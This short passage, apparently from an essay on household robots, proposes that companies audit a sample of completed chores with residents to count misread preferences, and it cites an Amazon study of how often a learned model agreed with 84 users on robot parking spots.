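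Lost belongings and misread preferences are harder to count because households don't notice or report them all. A company could review a random sample of completed chores with the residents and publish how many choices the residents would have made differently. Amazon's researchers have shown that this is practical on a small scale by publishing how often a learned model agreed with 84 users about where a robot should park.
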